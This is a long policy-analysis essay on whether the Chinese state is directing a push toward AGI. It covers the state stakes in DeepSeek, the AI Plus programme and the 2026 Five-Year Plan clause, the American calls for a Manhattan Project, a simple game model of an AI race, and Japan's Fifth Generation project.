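A state shareholder can matter even if it never wins a vote. Beraja and colleagues found that private investors often follow a government fund into a company. This probably mattered less for DeepSeek than it would for an unknown start-up, since Tencent and CATL had their own reasons to invest. But the AI fund's stake may reassure a hospital or provincial government considering buying DeepSeek's services.

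The stake can also provide information about DeepSeek. Chinese company law lets any direct shareholder in a limited-liability company ask to inspect its accounts, however small the shareholding. Investors in the partnerships invest in DeepSeek indirectly and depend more on what Liang chooses to tell them. Officials could get much of the same information anyway by asking for it through the regulator or the local government.

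DeepSeek needs chips and data centres, and China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites in the reported two-trillion-yuan computing plan. A friendly shareholder like either company might find room for DeepSeek in a new cluster, but only exclusive use of a very large cluster would suggest a state programme.

A small early stake may also make it easier to buy more later. 杨 cites a person close to the deal who said that first-round investors had priority in the second round.

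All of this gives the state influence, but none of it amounts to directing the work. Liang was pursuing AGI before the state invested, so the investment cannot have caused that pursuit. Evidence of direction would be a change of course that he had resisted, such as a halt to open releases or the transfer of his best researchers to a government project, and no such change is visible. In September 2026 DeepSeek released another model, V4.1-Flash, as it might have done without the investment. But a few months is a short time to judge by, and a founder who wants to please officials may adjust his plans before they ask.

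The two rounds are better evidence of concentration. Together they raised about $23 billion, more than twice the value of all AI venture deals PitchBook counted in China in 2025. Capital is going to one laboratory whose stated aim is AGI, and state-owned companies now supply some of it. But at least two-thirds of the money came from Liang and non-state investors, and Alibaba alone had planned to spend almost as much on infrastructure in a single year.

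The state investors' aims are less clear. They knew what Liang wanted, so they were at least willing to pay for research on AGI. According to 杨, however, most of the industrial companies in the second round hoped to use DeepSeek's technology in their own businesses. A telephone company, for example, might invest to improve its customer-service system and sell its shares at a profit, without caring much about AGI.

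The AI fund has reportedly also invested in Moonshot AI, a direct competitor of DeepSeek, and in Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou. These investments suggest that the fund is not backing a single champion. As a minority shareholder, it cannot move people and money between DeepSeek and Moonshot the way the managers of the Manhattan Project could between rival methods. Kling fits a commercial strategy better than a drive toward AGI, because video generators already have paying customers in advertising and entertainment.

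DeepSeek's planned stock market listing may give officials more power over it than any of these shareholdings. The company has hired CITIC Securities, now also one of its investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. 刘 relays reports that it plans to file a prospectus by the end of 2026 and to list in 2027. The exchange must approve the listing and the national securities regulator must register it, and Ant Group's experience in 2020 showed that the authorities are prepared to step in very late. Until the shares begin trading, Liang and his investors will have a strong reason to avoid a quarrel with the government.

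## AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan: what official documents say about general AI

Official documents ought to be a more direct guide to whether officials want AGI than the state's shares in DeepSeek, which are hard to interpret. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the leadership published three important texts on AI: a summary of a speech by Xi to the Politburo, the State Council's AI Plus programme, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. General AI appears by name only in the Five-Year Plan, in a clause of twelve Chinese characters. Analysts disagree about what the clause means, and about whether the many pages on factories, hospitals and phones are also part of a drive toward AGI.

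### One phrase, two translations

The Chinese phrase for general AI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general or in common use. Some translators render the phrase as "artificial general intelligence" and others as "general-purpose AI". The second translation could describe a chatbot that drafts letters and answers legal questions, as opposed to a program that only reads X-rays.

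William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think this dispute is a distraction. They told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that the Chinese term and the English one began as names for the same idea. The Chinese phrase was proposed by Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel, who popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but had worried about how people would take the initials GAI. Hannas and Chang add that in the thousands of Chinese documents on AI their team has studied, writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

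That is good evidence about scientists, who read and cite foreign work, but weaker evidence about officials. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, argues in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the Five-Year Plan that the official term describes how many uses a tool has, whereas American definitions usually compare the system with a human mind. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), published in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, accepts either translation but cautions that the Chinese words don't necessarily carry the connotations of "AGI".

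Officials also use *tongyong* in a related phrase whose meaning is clearer. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan for both *tongyong* large models and industry-specific ones, and the Five-Year Plan contains the same pair. A *tongyong* model in this sense is one that isn't designed for a single industry. This shows that the word has an everyday sense in industrial policy, though it doesn't settle what the longer phrase means.

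### From a research list to the Politburo

Official documents used the phrase "general AI" well before ChatGPT. Matthew Johnson points out in a Jamestown Foundation article that the 2017 national AI plan listed "data-driven" general AI models and theory as a research topic, along with systems that can explain their results and generalise well. He takes this to mean that generalisable intelligence was a core target from the start. But in machine learning, generalising ordinarily means performing well on examples that were not in the training data. A face-recognition system has to generalise to identify someone from a new photograph. Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI, which is difficult to reconcile with his reading of the list.

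China's top leaders first used the term "general AI" in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. According to ChinaTalk, the Politburo stressed developing general AI and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. In ChinaTalk's staged debate, the believer argues that everyone in the field was talking about AGI at the time, so the leaders must at least have discussed AI with human-level abilities. The sceptic replies that the leaders were probably thinking mostly of large language models, which had just drawn so much attention.

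The Party's newspapers usually explain important Politburo announcements. A couple of months after the meeting, an opinion article in *People's Daily* cited it and distinguished general-purpose AI, which can do several kinds of task, from specialised AI. The article described general-purpose systems as still at an early stage.

The industry ministry then made general AI one focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), humanoid robots and brain–computer interfaces. The general AI projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025. In March of that year, xAI's first Colossus data centre had nearly 200 times as many chips. Ministry officials would presumably have set a higher target if they had thought the Politburo had ordered a race to AGI.

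Matt Sheehan writes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, effectively blocked the wide release of large language models for the first eight months of 2023. Companies could still do research during that time, so the delay is compatible with a long-term interest in AGI, though it is harder to reconcile with urgency about developing it.

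A February 2025 article in *People's Daily* by Gao Wen, the scientist who had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, is some evidence on the other side. Gao wrote that the world was passing from "weak AI to strong AI" and that the technology was a commanding height in the competition between great powers. He was not setting policy, but the editors of the Party's newspaper evidently considered his view acceptable to publish.

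### Xi's Politburo session of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 Xi chaired the Politburo's second study session on AI. A study session lasts about two hours, and most of it is usually a lecture by an outside expert. According to ChinaTalk, Party staff choose the lecturer and may hold as many as three rehearsals, and one professor spent more than three months preparing. The leader then speaks, and state media publish a summary. The sessions seldom introduce new policies, but they can influence later ones. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 session.

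Xinhua's official summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), tells officials in its headline to be self-reliant and "strongly oriented toward applications". Xi invoked the new whole-nation system and wanted to concentrate effort on high-end chips and basic software. If this was a call to mobilise, it was aimed at the equipment AI runs on. He also called for companies to lead an innovation system that would bring in universities, research institutes and users.

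The summary does not mention AGI. Helen Toner of CSET noted in DigiChina's *Forum* on the session that it also omits generative AI, large language models and reasoning models. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition. Toner thought the Politburo did not want to put the newer developments at the centre, at least for an outside audience. The absence of AGI is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the summary also leaves out large language models, which Xi certainly knew about. DeepSeek's R1 had been national news for three months, and he had met the company's founder.

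The emphasis on applications is better evidence, because someone chose to put it in the headline. ChinaTalk compared the summary with the one from 2018, which had similar phrases about needs and problems but gave them much less prominence. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States through AI adoption. Her evidence was that, since ChatGPT's release, the government had reformed markets and made data and computing power easier to get, but had not put key resources behind hand-picked AGI champions.

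Paul Triolo read the same summary as a sign of alarm. In his view, Chinese leaders increasingly believed that the United States meant to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage, and Xi's demand for domestically made chips was a response to that threat. His reading is compatible with Loke's, because a government that fears losing foreign chips will want its own whether it plans to train one enormous model or run millions of small ones.

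Xi also said AI brought "unprecedented risks" and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. In ChinaTalk's debate, the believer argues that people who fear extreme risks from AI must think it could become extremely powerful. The Five-Year Plan repeats much of Xi's language but gives little support to this argument. According to AI Safety in China, the only risks the plan gives as examples are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

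### AI Plus and what its targets count

AI Plus is the usual name for the programme set out in *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which China's State Council published on 26 August 2025. The name follows "Internet Plus", a 2015 campaign, and refers to combining AI with a particular sector. Sheehan reports that the National Development and Reform Commission wrote the document. The programme has six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. Within these, officials are to promote AI in areas including crop breeding, elderly care, public tenders, carbon markets and philosophy research.

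Its best-known targets are for adoption. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and intelligent agents is to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The programme lists connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearable devices as smart terminals. In the Chinese text, the rate also covers "other applications", so the category is open-ended.

The targets have no stated denominator. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether the percentages applied to the six fields or to the whole economy. Their answers differed, and most said the text was unclear. A factory might have 100 workers, 80 of whom carry an AI phone, and ten production lines, one of which an AI agent runs. Its adoption rate would be 80 per cent if officials counted workers with a device, 10 per cent if they counted production lines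 run by an agent, and 100 per cent if they counted factories that use any AI.

China would not need AGI to meet any of these measures. It could pass 90 per cent with phones and chatbots that people can already buy. Sheehan considers the targets close to impossible in any strict sense and thinks their vagueness shows they are gestures. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a MERICS analysis, Rebecca Arcesati similarly describes them as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts.

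As part of the programme, the State Council promised to support frontier research, including work on basic theory, several technical paths at once, new model architectures and more efficient ways of training models. It also wanted faster progress on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. But these passages appear under basic support, along with data, training courses and technical standards, after a much longer account of AI's intended uses. Sheehan notes that the document does not present AGI as the source of the changes it describes and gives frontier development relatively little attention.

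He calls this kind of policy "call-and-response" because, as with the 2017 plan, the leadership names a priority and leaves officials and companies to decide how to act on it. He believes the method worked after 2015 and after 2017, when local governments had plenty of money and private investors followed the state's lead. In September 2025 he doubted that either condition still held. Government revenue had fallen from about 25 per cent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 per cent, and private investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped sharply since 2021. Fitting AI into a production line is also much harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app.

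Sheehan also saw reasons for optimism. The programme gives officials political cover to try things that might fail. It may also encourage courts to let developers train models on copyrighted material. The richest cities, where most AI companies are, can still afford subsidies. On balance he still leaned toward pessimism, and thought that if AI did spread quickly, the policy would deserve little of the credit.

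Investment has since recovered in an unexpected area, the development of more intelligent models. DeepSeek raised money for this in 2026, whereas the programme's main purpose was to spread the use of AI. Such investment does not automatically benefit the small specialised firms that Sheehan thought would have to fit AI into factories and offices.

The known follow-up documents keep the programme's emphasis on using AI. A policy on AI in energy appeared within weeks. A policy on manufacturing, translated by CSET, pairs the development of AI technology with its use in existing industries and sets goals for 2027. In December 2025 the city of Chongqing issued an action plan with adoption targets of 70 per cent for 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and 80 per cent for 2027.

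### The clause in the Five-Year Plan

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the new Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The Chinese government's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* says the plan sets out the state's strategic intentions and the government's priorities. The plan has 62 chapters, on subjects ranging from pensions to the armed forces. Most of its provisions on AI are in three chapters on digital technology. The first covers computing power, algorithms and data, the second covers applications, and the third covers regulation.

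Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in the DigiChina collection, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the previous one. AI Safety in China counted 30. The two must have used different rules, but on either count AI has become far more prominent. According to AI Safety in China, the previous plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, whereas the new one focuses mainly on putting it to productive use. Much of the new plan's wording comes almost word for word from AI Plus.

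The plan mentions general AI at the end of a sentence about other technologies. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on an internet forum about AI, quotes the sentence in full. The first half encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied intelligence and swarm intelligence. The second half is the twelve-character clause, which promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The post expresses alarm, but also remarks that half a sentence in a 140-page document suggests the drafters did not understand how important AGI would be.

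Analysts have focused on the verb "explore". Trivium China thinks it suggests that the central government is not convinced that building ever larger models is the only route to more general AI, or that it does not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. AI Safety in China thinks the wording does not imply a near date or confidence in any one route. The Beijing city government's 2023 measures used almost the same wording for embodied and brain-inspired systems. If the national drafters meant something similar, the clause is intended to keep work on alternatives to large language models going, which would suit the state institutes that doubt those models.

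Trivium calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, which is true only if the phrase in the 2017 research list did not mean AGI. AI Safety in China more cautiously calls it the first reference in a major national document since the Politburo's brief mention in 2023.

Premier Li Qiang presented his annual work report at the same meeting of the legislature. AGI is not among the tasks it sets for the year. Li promised faster adoption of AI agents, support for open-source developers and better governance of AI. Costigan concludes that general AI was worth including in the five-year plan but not pressing enough for the one-year plan. The 2025 report did not list AGI either. Li had consulted Liang Wenfeng on the draft, but the final text praised AI phones and computers and the wide use of large models, as ChinaTalk's sceptic observes.

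| Document or meeting | What it contains on general AI |
|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | One item in a list of research topics |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | A call to develop it and build an innovation ecosystem |
| Industry ministry's funding round | A category for projects, with sites of 1,024 processors |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | No mention in the published summary |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Not named; support for several technical paths |
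| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | One clause, to "explore" paths to it |
| Government work report, March 2026 | No mention |

Ben Murphy, who manages translation at CSET, notes that the Five-Year Plan has a whole chapter on making companies the main force in innovation, whereas the previous plan called for this only once. Leading companies are to have more say in national decisions on technology. On state-funded projects, they are to have more freedom to choose their technical routes, their partners and how they spend the money. Murphy adds that the plan gives few specifics, so it is unclear how much freedom they will get. Still, if the drafters had been preparing to put AGI under central command, they would have had little reason to move the formal rules in this direction.

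### How much weight the clause can bear

The best argument for taking the clause seriously is that it appears in a five-year plan, which shapes budgets, regulation and officials' priorities across the country and outranks AI Plus. Sheehan ranks AI Plus below the 2017 plan and the 2023 rules on generative AI, but above the many other AI regulations and standards. Drafters of such documents choose their words carefully, so the phrase would not have been included by accident.

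"Explore" is a weak verb, however. In the same plan, the government promises "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" for chips, machine tools and basic software. It uses "explore" for things it would like but has not yet committed to, such as ultra-large computing clusters. In AI Plus, the State Council used the same word for health assistants that everybody could afford. The word therefore means that leaders have not ordered anyone to deliver AGI, but not necessarily that they doubt it is possible.

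The clause sets no number or date and names no responsible ministry, whereas AI adoption has two dated targets. Zheng Shanjie, who heads the planning agency, also cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same sum as in the 2017 plan. The clause specifies no funding either, but AI-powered devices were to be added to the government's consumer goods subsidies in 2026, according to Trivium.

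A commenter on the forum post argued persuasively that the clause deserves more weight. A five-year plan usually influences how the Party judges provincial leaders, so including general AI in this one could commit resources in a way that the 2017 plan did not. That depends on what provincial leaders can show their superiors. Adoption is easy to report. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeated the national adoption goal of 90 per cent by 2030 and added a target of more than 250 billion yuan for the city's core AI industries. A city's progress in exploring paths to AGI cannot be reported as a percentage. An ambitious official could still found an institute or hold a competition, as several had done before the plan, and could now cite a higher authority for it.

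The clarifications that follow official statements have so far mattered most. The Politburo's 2023 statement sounded more ambitious than the 2026 clause, but it was followed by an explanatory article and some modest data centres. The same commenter expected more concrete policies within months. The known follow-ups concern manufacturing, energy and local adoption, and the ministers who spoke at the legislature in March mostly restated what was already in the plan or the work report. A national document on general AI with its own budget and a body in charge would change the assessment a great deal.

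The translation dispute matters less than the rest of the sentence, in which the government promises only to look for routes to a kind of AI. That means human-level AI if Hannas and Chang are right about the noun, or more versatile AI if Costigan is. Under either reading, researchers could cite the promise in a grant application, but it would not oblige a ministry to give one laboratory the country's chips.

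### Whether spreading AI is part of a push for AGI

Johnson, in the Jamestown article, thinks the Party pursues applications and AGI as two parts of one strategy, so it is a mistake to weigh them against each other in this way. In his account, widespread use of AI brings growth, income for companies and political support, while breakthroughs in frontier models give China a capability that no foreign government can cut off. A text about hospitals and factories is therefore not evidence that leaders are indifferent to AGI, because income from current models helps fund later ones.

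The economic part of this argument is sound, and it applies to American developers too. Johnson wrote in October 2025, five months before general AI appeared in the Five-Year Plan, and its inclusion fits his claim that AGI was becoming an explicit goal. His claim that this shift has been steady fits the record less well, since the phrase appeared in 2017 and 2023 but was absent from both of the leadership's main statements on AI in 2025.

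His reading of AI Plus is less convincing, because he reads AGI into texts about something broader or more ordinary. He writes that by setting targets for agents and smart terminals, the State Council in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but the terminals include phones, cars and household appliances. He also describes the programme's "AI-native" companies as having operations rooted in general intelligence, whereas the State Council describes their operations as based on AI, without the word "general". He treats the industry ministry's meeting of June 2025 as the moment when AGI entered industrial strategy, although the passage he quotes shows that officials were discussing general and industry-specific large models.

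Johnson infers that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary, but some of his evidence is about companies. He quotes Eddie Wu of Alibaba, who said that AGI was certain and that the final goal was superintelligence. Wu may well have told officials the same thing, though his speech shows what Alibaba wants investors and customers to hear. Robin Li of Baidu, by contrast, has said publicly that the best current AI is far from AGI.

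The larger difficulty is that almost any AI policy would count as pursuit of AGI on this view, including a subsidy for smart watches. Spreading AI and pursuing AGI can be told apart only where they compete for a scarce resource, which in China is advanced chips. A chip that is answering patients' questions in a provincial hospital can't be training a frontier model at the same time. If spreading AI were chiefly a means to AGI, officials should be willing to slow it down when the leading laboratories run short of chips. But their stated priorities for computing power favor cheap and easy access for smaller companies.

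Costigan's view probably fits the documents best. She thinks Beijing considers AGI worth researching and tacitly supports it, provided the result is useful and reasonably safe, but does not want the whole industry to pursue it. Liang can say in public that he wants to build AGI, and the state will invest in his company. Local officials, meanwhile, learn from the same documents that they will be rewarded for getting AI into workplaces.

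### Could the focus on applications be a screen?

Julian Gewirtz, an American China specialist, has asked whether the public emphasis on applications might hide a real focus on AGI. Sheehan, who reports the question, considers it reasonable and does not rule out a hidden AGI programme. But he argues that AI Plus is likely to be the Party's largest effort in the coming years to mobilise its scarce money, chips, talent and administrative energy, and that it directs them toward applications.

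How reliably an official text shows China's intentions depends heavily on its audience. In early 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's science commission, said that China would not "blindly follow trends" or join in unrestrained international competition. ChinaTalk's believer dismisses this as diplomatic talk meant to avoid frightening Americans, and that may be right. The State Council, however, addressed AI Plus to every provincial government and ministry, which use it to decide what to fund. If the document were a deception, it would mislead these officials as much as foreign analysts, and they would spend years funding the wrong things.

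A small secret programme could avoid that drawback, because it would need no help from the provinces. But a government that wanted to hide its interest in AGI would also have had good reason to leave the phrase out of the Five-Year Plan, because foreign analysts were certain to search the plan for it.

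## The call for an American Manhattan Project and the race narrative

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI. Congress created the USCC in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved, makes 32 recommendations and lists this one first among the ten it ranks as most important. General AI appeared in China's Five-Year Plan sixteen months later.

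### What the commission proposed

The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and authority for large, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence purchasing. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, so a chipmaker that could not fill all its orders would have to serve the AGI programme first.

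The recommendation has no budget, deadline or lead agency. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the design to the executive branch. If officials paid several companies to pursue AGI in their own ways, the programme would add public money to competition between private companies. If they chose one developer and used the DX rating to take chips from everyone else, it would be much closer to the Manhattan Project. No public Chinese order is known to have gone that far.

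### The evidence on China

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter of the USCC's report that sets out the commission's case about China, describes a "state-centric approach" that dates back to Mao and has become more centralised under Xi. It cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that about 60 per cent of the money in Chinese science and technology comes from government-related sources, once tax breaks and off-budget finance are included. In official statistics, the government's share of research spending is about 20 per cent in both China and the United States. Both figures cover all of science, so they are weak evidence about AI.

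Much of the chapter's evidence on AI suggests that China is not running a single programme. It counts about 50 Chinese companies developing models in June 2024, compared with relatively few large American ones. It quotes Robin Li of Baidu, who thought China was wasting computing power on too many language models. It reports that most government guidance funds fall short of their ambitions, and judges that China is having "mixed success" in AI while the United States leads in most of what AI requires. However, the chapter calls some of China's efforts "ostensibly private", which hints at hidden state control.

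The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the report on the day it came out. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he writes that its 793 pages mention AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found nothing in the report to support this. Helberg did not answer his request for comment. Lovely added that he was not claiming that China isn't racing towards AGI.

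He also found mistakes that made him doubt the commission's grasp of the technology. The report mentions a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model". Its definition of AGI covers systems "as good as or better than" people, but also requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. People running a programme with that definition could not tell when they had finished. The errors weaken the commission's authority on AI but have no bearing on what China is doing.

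Lovely's main objection has one gap, which is that the commission's best evidence on China may not be public. The commission received classified briefings and put some of what it learned in a classified annex. But other classified findings have been made public as a conclusion without the supporting evidence, and the published report doesn't include even a conclusion of that kind about China. Its readers had to rely on a commissioner's remark to a news agency for the central premise.

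The commission's own staff later described a different contest. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission's research working group, argues that American laboratories are betting on huge models while China is betting on open models and rapid adoption. It describes two cycles that reinforce each other. In the digital cycle, cheap open models attract users, who improve the models, which then attract more users. In the physical cycle, factories and robots that run on AI produce data that developers can use to train better systems. American export controls mainly affect the digital cycle.

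Luong also distinguishes AGI from China's "general AI", which she associates with broad abilities and industrial productivity. She cites a CSET study led by William Hannas for this distinction, although Hannas has argued that Chinese writers use the two terms interchangeably. She leaves open whether China prefers its approach or adopted it because it lacked chips. By her figures, the largest American training run of 2025 for which she had public data, xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computing as the largest Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If she is right about the two cycles, the United States could win a race to AGI and still lose markets and industrial data to China, and a Manhattan Project for AGI would do little to prevent that.

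### How companies used the argument

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and it received over 10,000 comments (White House, *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). Concern about China's progress appears in nearly every submission that Just Security examined.

On 13 March, seven weeks after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI (2025) sent its proposals in a letter signed by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek*, the letter describes the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030" in a sentence about America's approach to AGI. The 2017 plan has the same target date, but it set no deadline for AGI.

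The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reports that OpenAI also called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". OpenAI argued that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data on request, and that the Party could compel the company to make its models cause harm. These are reasonable grounds for keeping DeepSeek's service out of a power station or a defence ministry. They show that the state could coerce the company, but not that it ran the company. In March 2025 no state fund was known to own any of DeepSeek, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled it.

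OpenAI had commercial reasons to stress the threat. DeepSeek was giving away a model that competed with OpenAI's, and in the same submission OpenAI asked for relief from state laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing", which was fair, as DeepSeek's R1 had shown. In October OpenAI (2025) also linked America's lead to its own need for more electricity for data centres.

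The language of racing entered government policy that summer. The Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative" for the United States and its allies. The idea also has support among Democrats. Senator Elissa Slotkin has called for a Manhattan Project-like effort for AI, according to a *Foreign Policy* newsletter reposted by Personal Learnings.

### Is the race an American construction?

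Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, and Kristy Loke argue in an essay for The Wire China that American companies are racing mainly against one another. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and consider today's methods promising but probably insufficient. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. The government was instead promoting the use of AI and supporting open models that anyone could copy.

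Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke then ask who benefits from the belief that the US is in an AI race with China. American developers have cited the race when asking for energy projects, lighter regulation and access to copyrighted data. The belief also makes cooperating with China on safety look naive, although China had set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes and called for international work on AI risks. The Biden administration reportedly tightened chip controls partly to stay ahead on AGI, which made cooperation on safety harder.

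The essay claims that companies use the China argument for their own purposes and that China is not racing. OpenAI's submissions are good evidence for the first claim, but a company can profit from a warning that is true, so the second has to be judged by what China does. That claim has held up fairly well. The clause on general AI in the 2026 Five-Year Plan, which came after the essay, suggests more official interest than the essay implied, but it brought no known budget or central programme. Chinese calls for cooperation are weaker support, because a government that was behind would have reason to make them even if it were trying to catch up.

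Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American writer on AI, is also sceptical, concluding that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project". In a comment that Lovely added to his article, Gwern summarises what the physicist Steve Hsu heard from Chinese investors, officials and researchers in 2024. Nobody wanted to risk a billion dollars on one training run without enthusiastic support from the very top. People were content to let Americans take the first steps, then copy the results and sell them more cheaply.

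DeepSeek's fundraising in 2026 shows that the reluctance Hsu described had faded in at least one company. It is much less clear whether the leadership's reluctance has faded.

### Reasons to worry anyway

Intentions can change faster than a rival can respond. Hsu's account also supports this worry, because he thought Chinese scientists were cautious about new ideas but extremely good at following up once the government gave them a clear goal. China built its bomb in nine years while it was a poor country. It now has skilled developers, a national computing network and a commission that could take charge. Pooling them might produce results in a year or two, but it would not supply the missing chips.

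Some leading Chinese founders, including Liang, want AGI. Official texts are also openly competitive. In the 2017 plan, for example, the government told officials to seize the strategic initiative in international competition over AI. But most of that plan's targets concern industry, and a government can want the initiative in factories and chips without seeking AGI.

Sceptics have no easy answer to the argument that the motive behind a powerful model may not matter much to the people it could harm. A model that finds software flaws is equally useful to an army whether a company trained it to sell subscriptions or a ministry ordered it.

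Such a danger gives Washington a reason to protect its networks and keep its technical lead, whatever Beijing intends. It is a weaker reason for a crash programme, because American companies were already spending heavily on AI without a government order.

### How belief can start a race

A simple game shows why the decision to race depends so much on what each country believes about the other. Countries A and B each decide whether to race to AGI or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's results, and B's are the mirror image.

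| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 1 |

Both do best if both hold back, because they can develop AI more carefully. Suppose A thinks the chance that B will race is *p*. The average results are:

- **Holding back:** 4(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 4 − 4*p*
- **Racing:** 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 3 − 2*p*

Racing is better for A when 3 − 2*p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, or when *p* is above one half. If the winner will dominate the country left behind, so that the 0 becomes −4, holding back is worth 4 − 8*p* and racing is better once *p* is above one sixth. Two advisers who both put the chance of China racing at 30 per cent could therefore give opposite advice because one fears defeat more.

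Advocates of racing often assume a different game, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents as a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so evidence about China's intentions would not change the decision. That evidence matters only if a country prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is so dangerous that even the likely winner should prefer restraint.

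Misjudging who directs Chinese AI can make estimates of *p* too high. An American official who mistakes Liang's ambitions for the Party's, or a city's chatbot subsidies for part of a national AGI programme, may put the chance that China will race at 60 per cent when 10 per cent would be more accurate. In the first game, A loses 1 point if it races against a rival that would have held back. If B sees this and starts racing too, A ends up with 1 instead of 4. Chinese officials can also read the commission's report, and according to Paul Triolo they already feared an American bid for AGI.

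The opposite mistake can be worse. If B races, A loses 1 point by holding back in the first game, but 5 points in the second. People who expect the loser to be dominated therefore have a reason to race on thin evidence. They disagree with the sceptics partly about China and partly about whether a lead in AGI would let one country dominate another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out both sides. Some analysts fear that a far superior AI could find an enemy's missile submarines and disable its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, and others expect spies to erase any lead. Gwern asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two while China rushed to catch up.

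The game assumes that each country chooses once, in secret, between two options, but real countries can speed up slightly, watch the response and slow down again. It treats each country as a single player, though OpenAI may race because of Google, whatever the US government thinks of China. It also treats the benefits of racing as certain. If haste made it more likely that people would lose control of AI, racing alone might be worth 2 rather than 3, and the threshold in the first game would rise from one half to two thirds. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides may reach very different estimates of who is ahead.

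### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Americans had faced a foreign state's AI programme before. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, meant to reason by logic, use many processors at once, understand speech and translate between languages. A new institute in Tokyo, led by Kazuhiro Fuchi, ran the work with researchers on loan from the country's main electronics companies. The government spent more than 50 billion yen, or roughly $400 million.

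Foreign observers had good reason to take the project seriously, because an earlier project by the same ministry had helped Japanese companies catch up in memory chips. *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the leading American AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, warned that Japan could take control of the computer industry and urged an American response.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative that year and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. Its goals included a self-driving vehicle and an electronic assistant for fighter pilots. The agency had its own reasons for wanting these, but the Japanese project helped persuade Congress. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, which put about £350 million of public and private money into computing research over five years. American companies formed a research consortium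 in Texas, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law to make such ventures easier.

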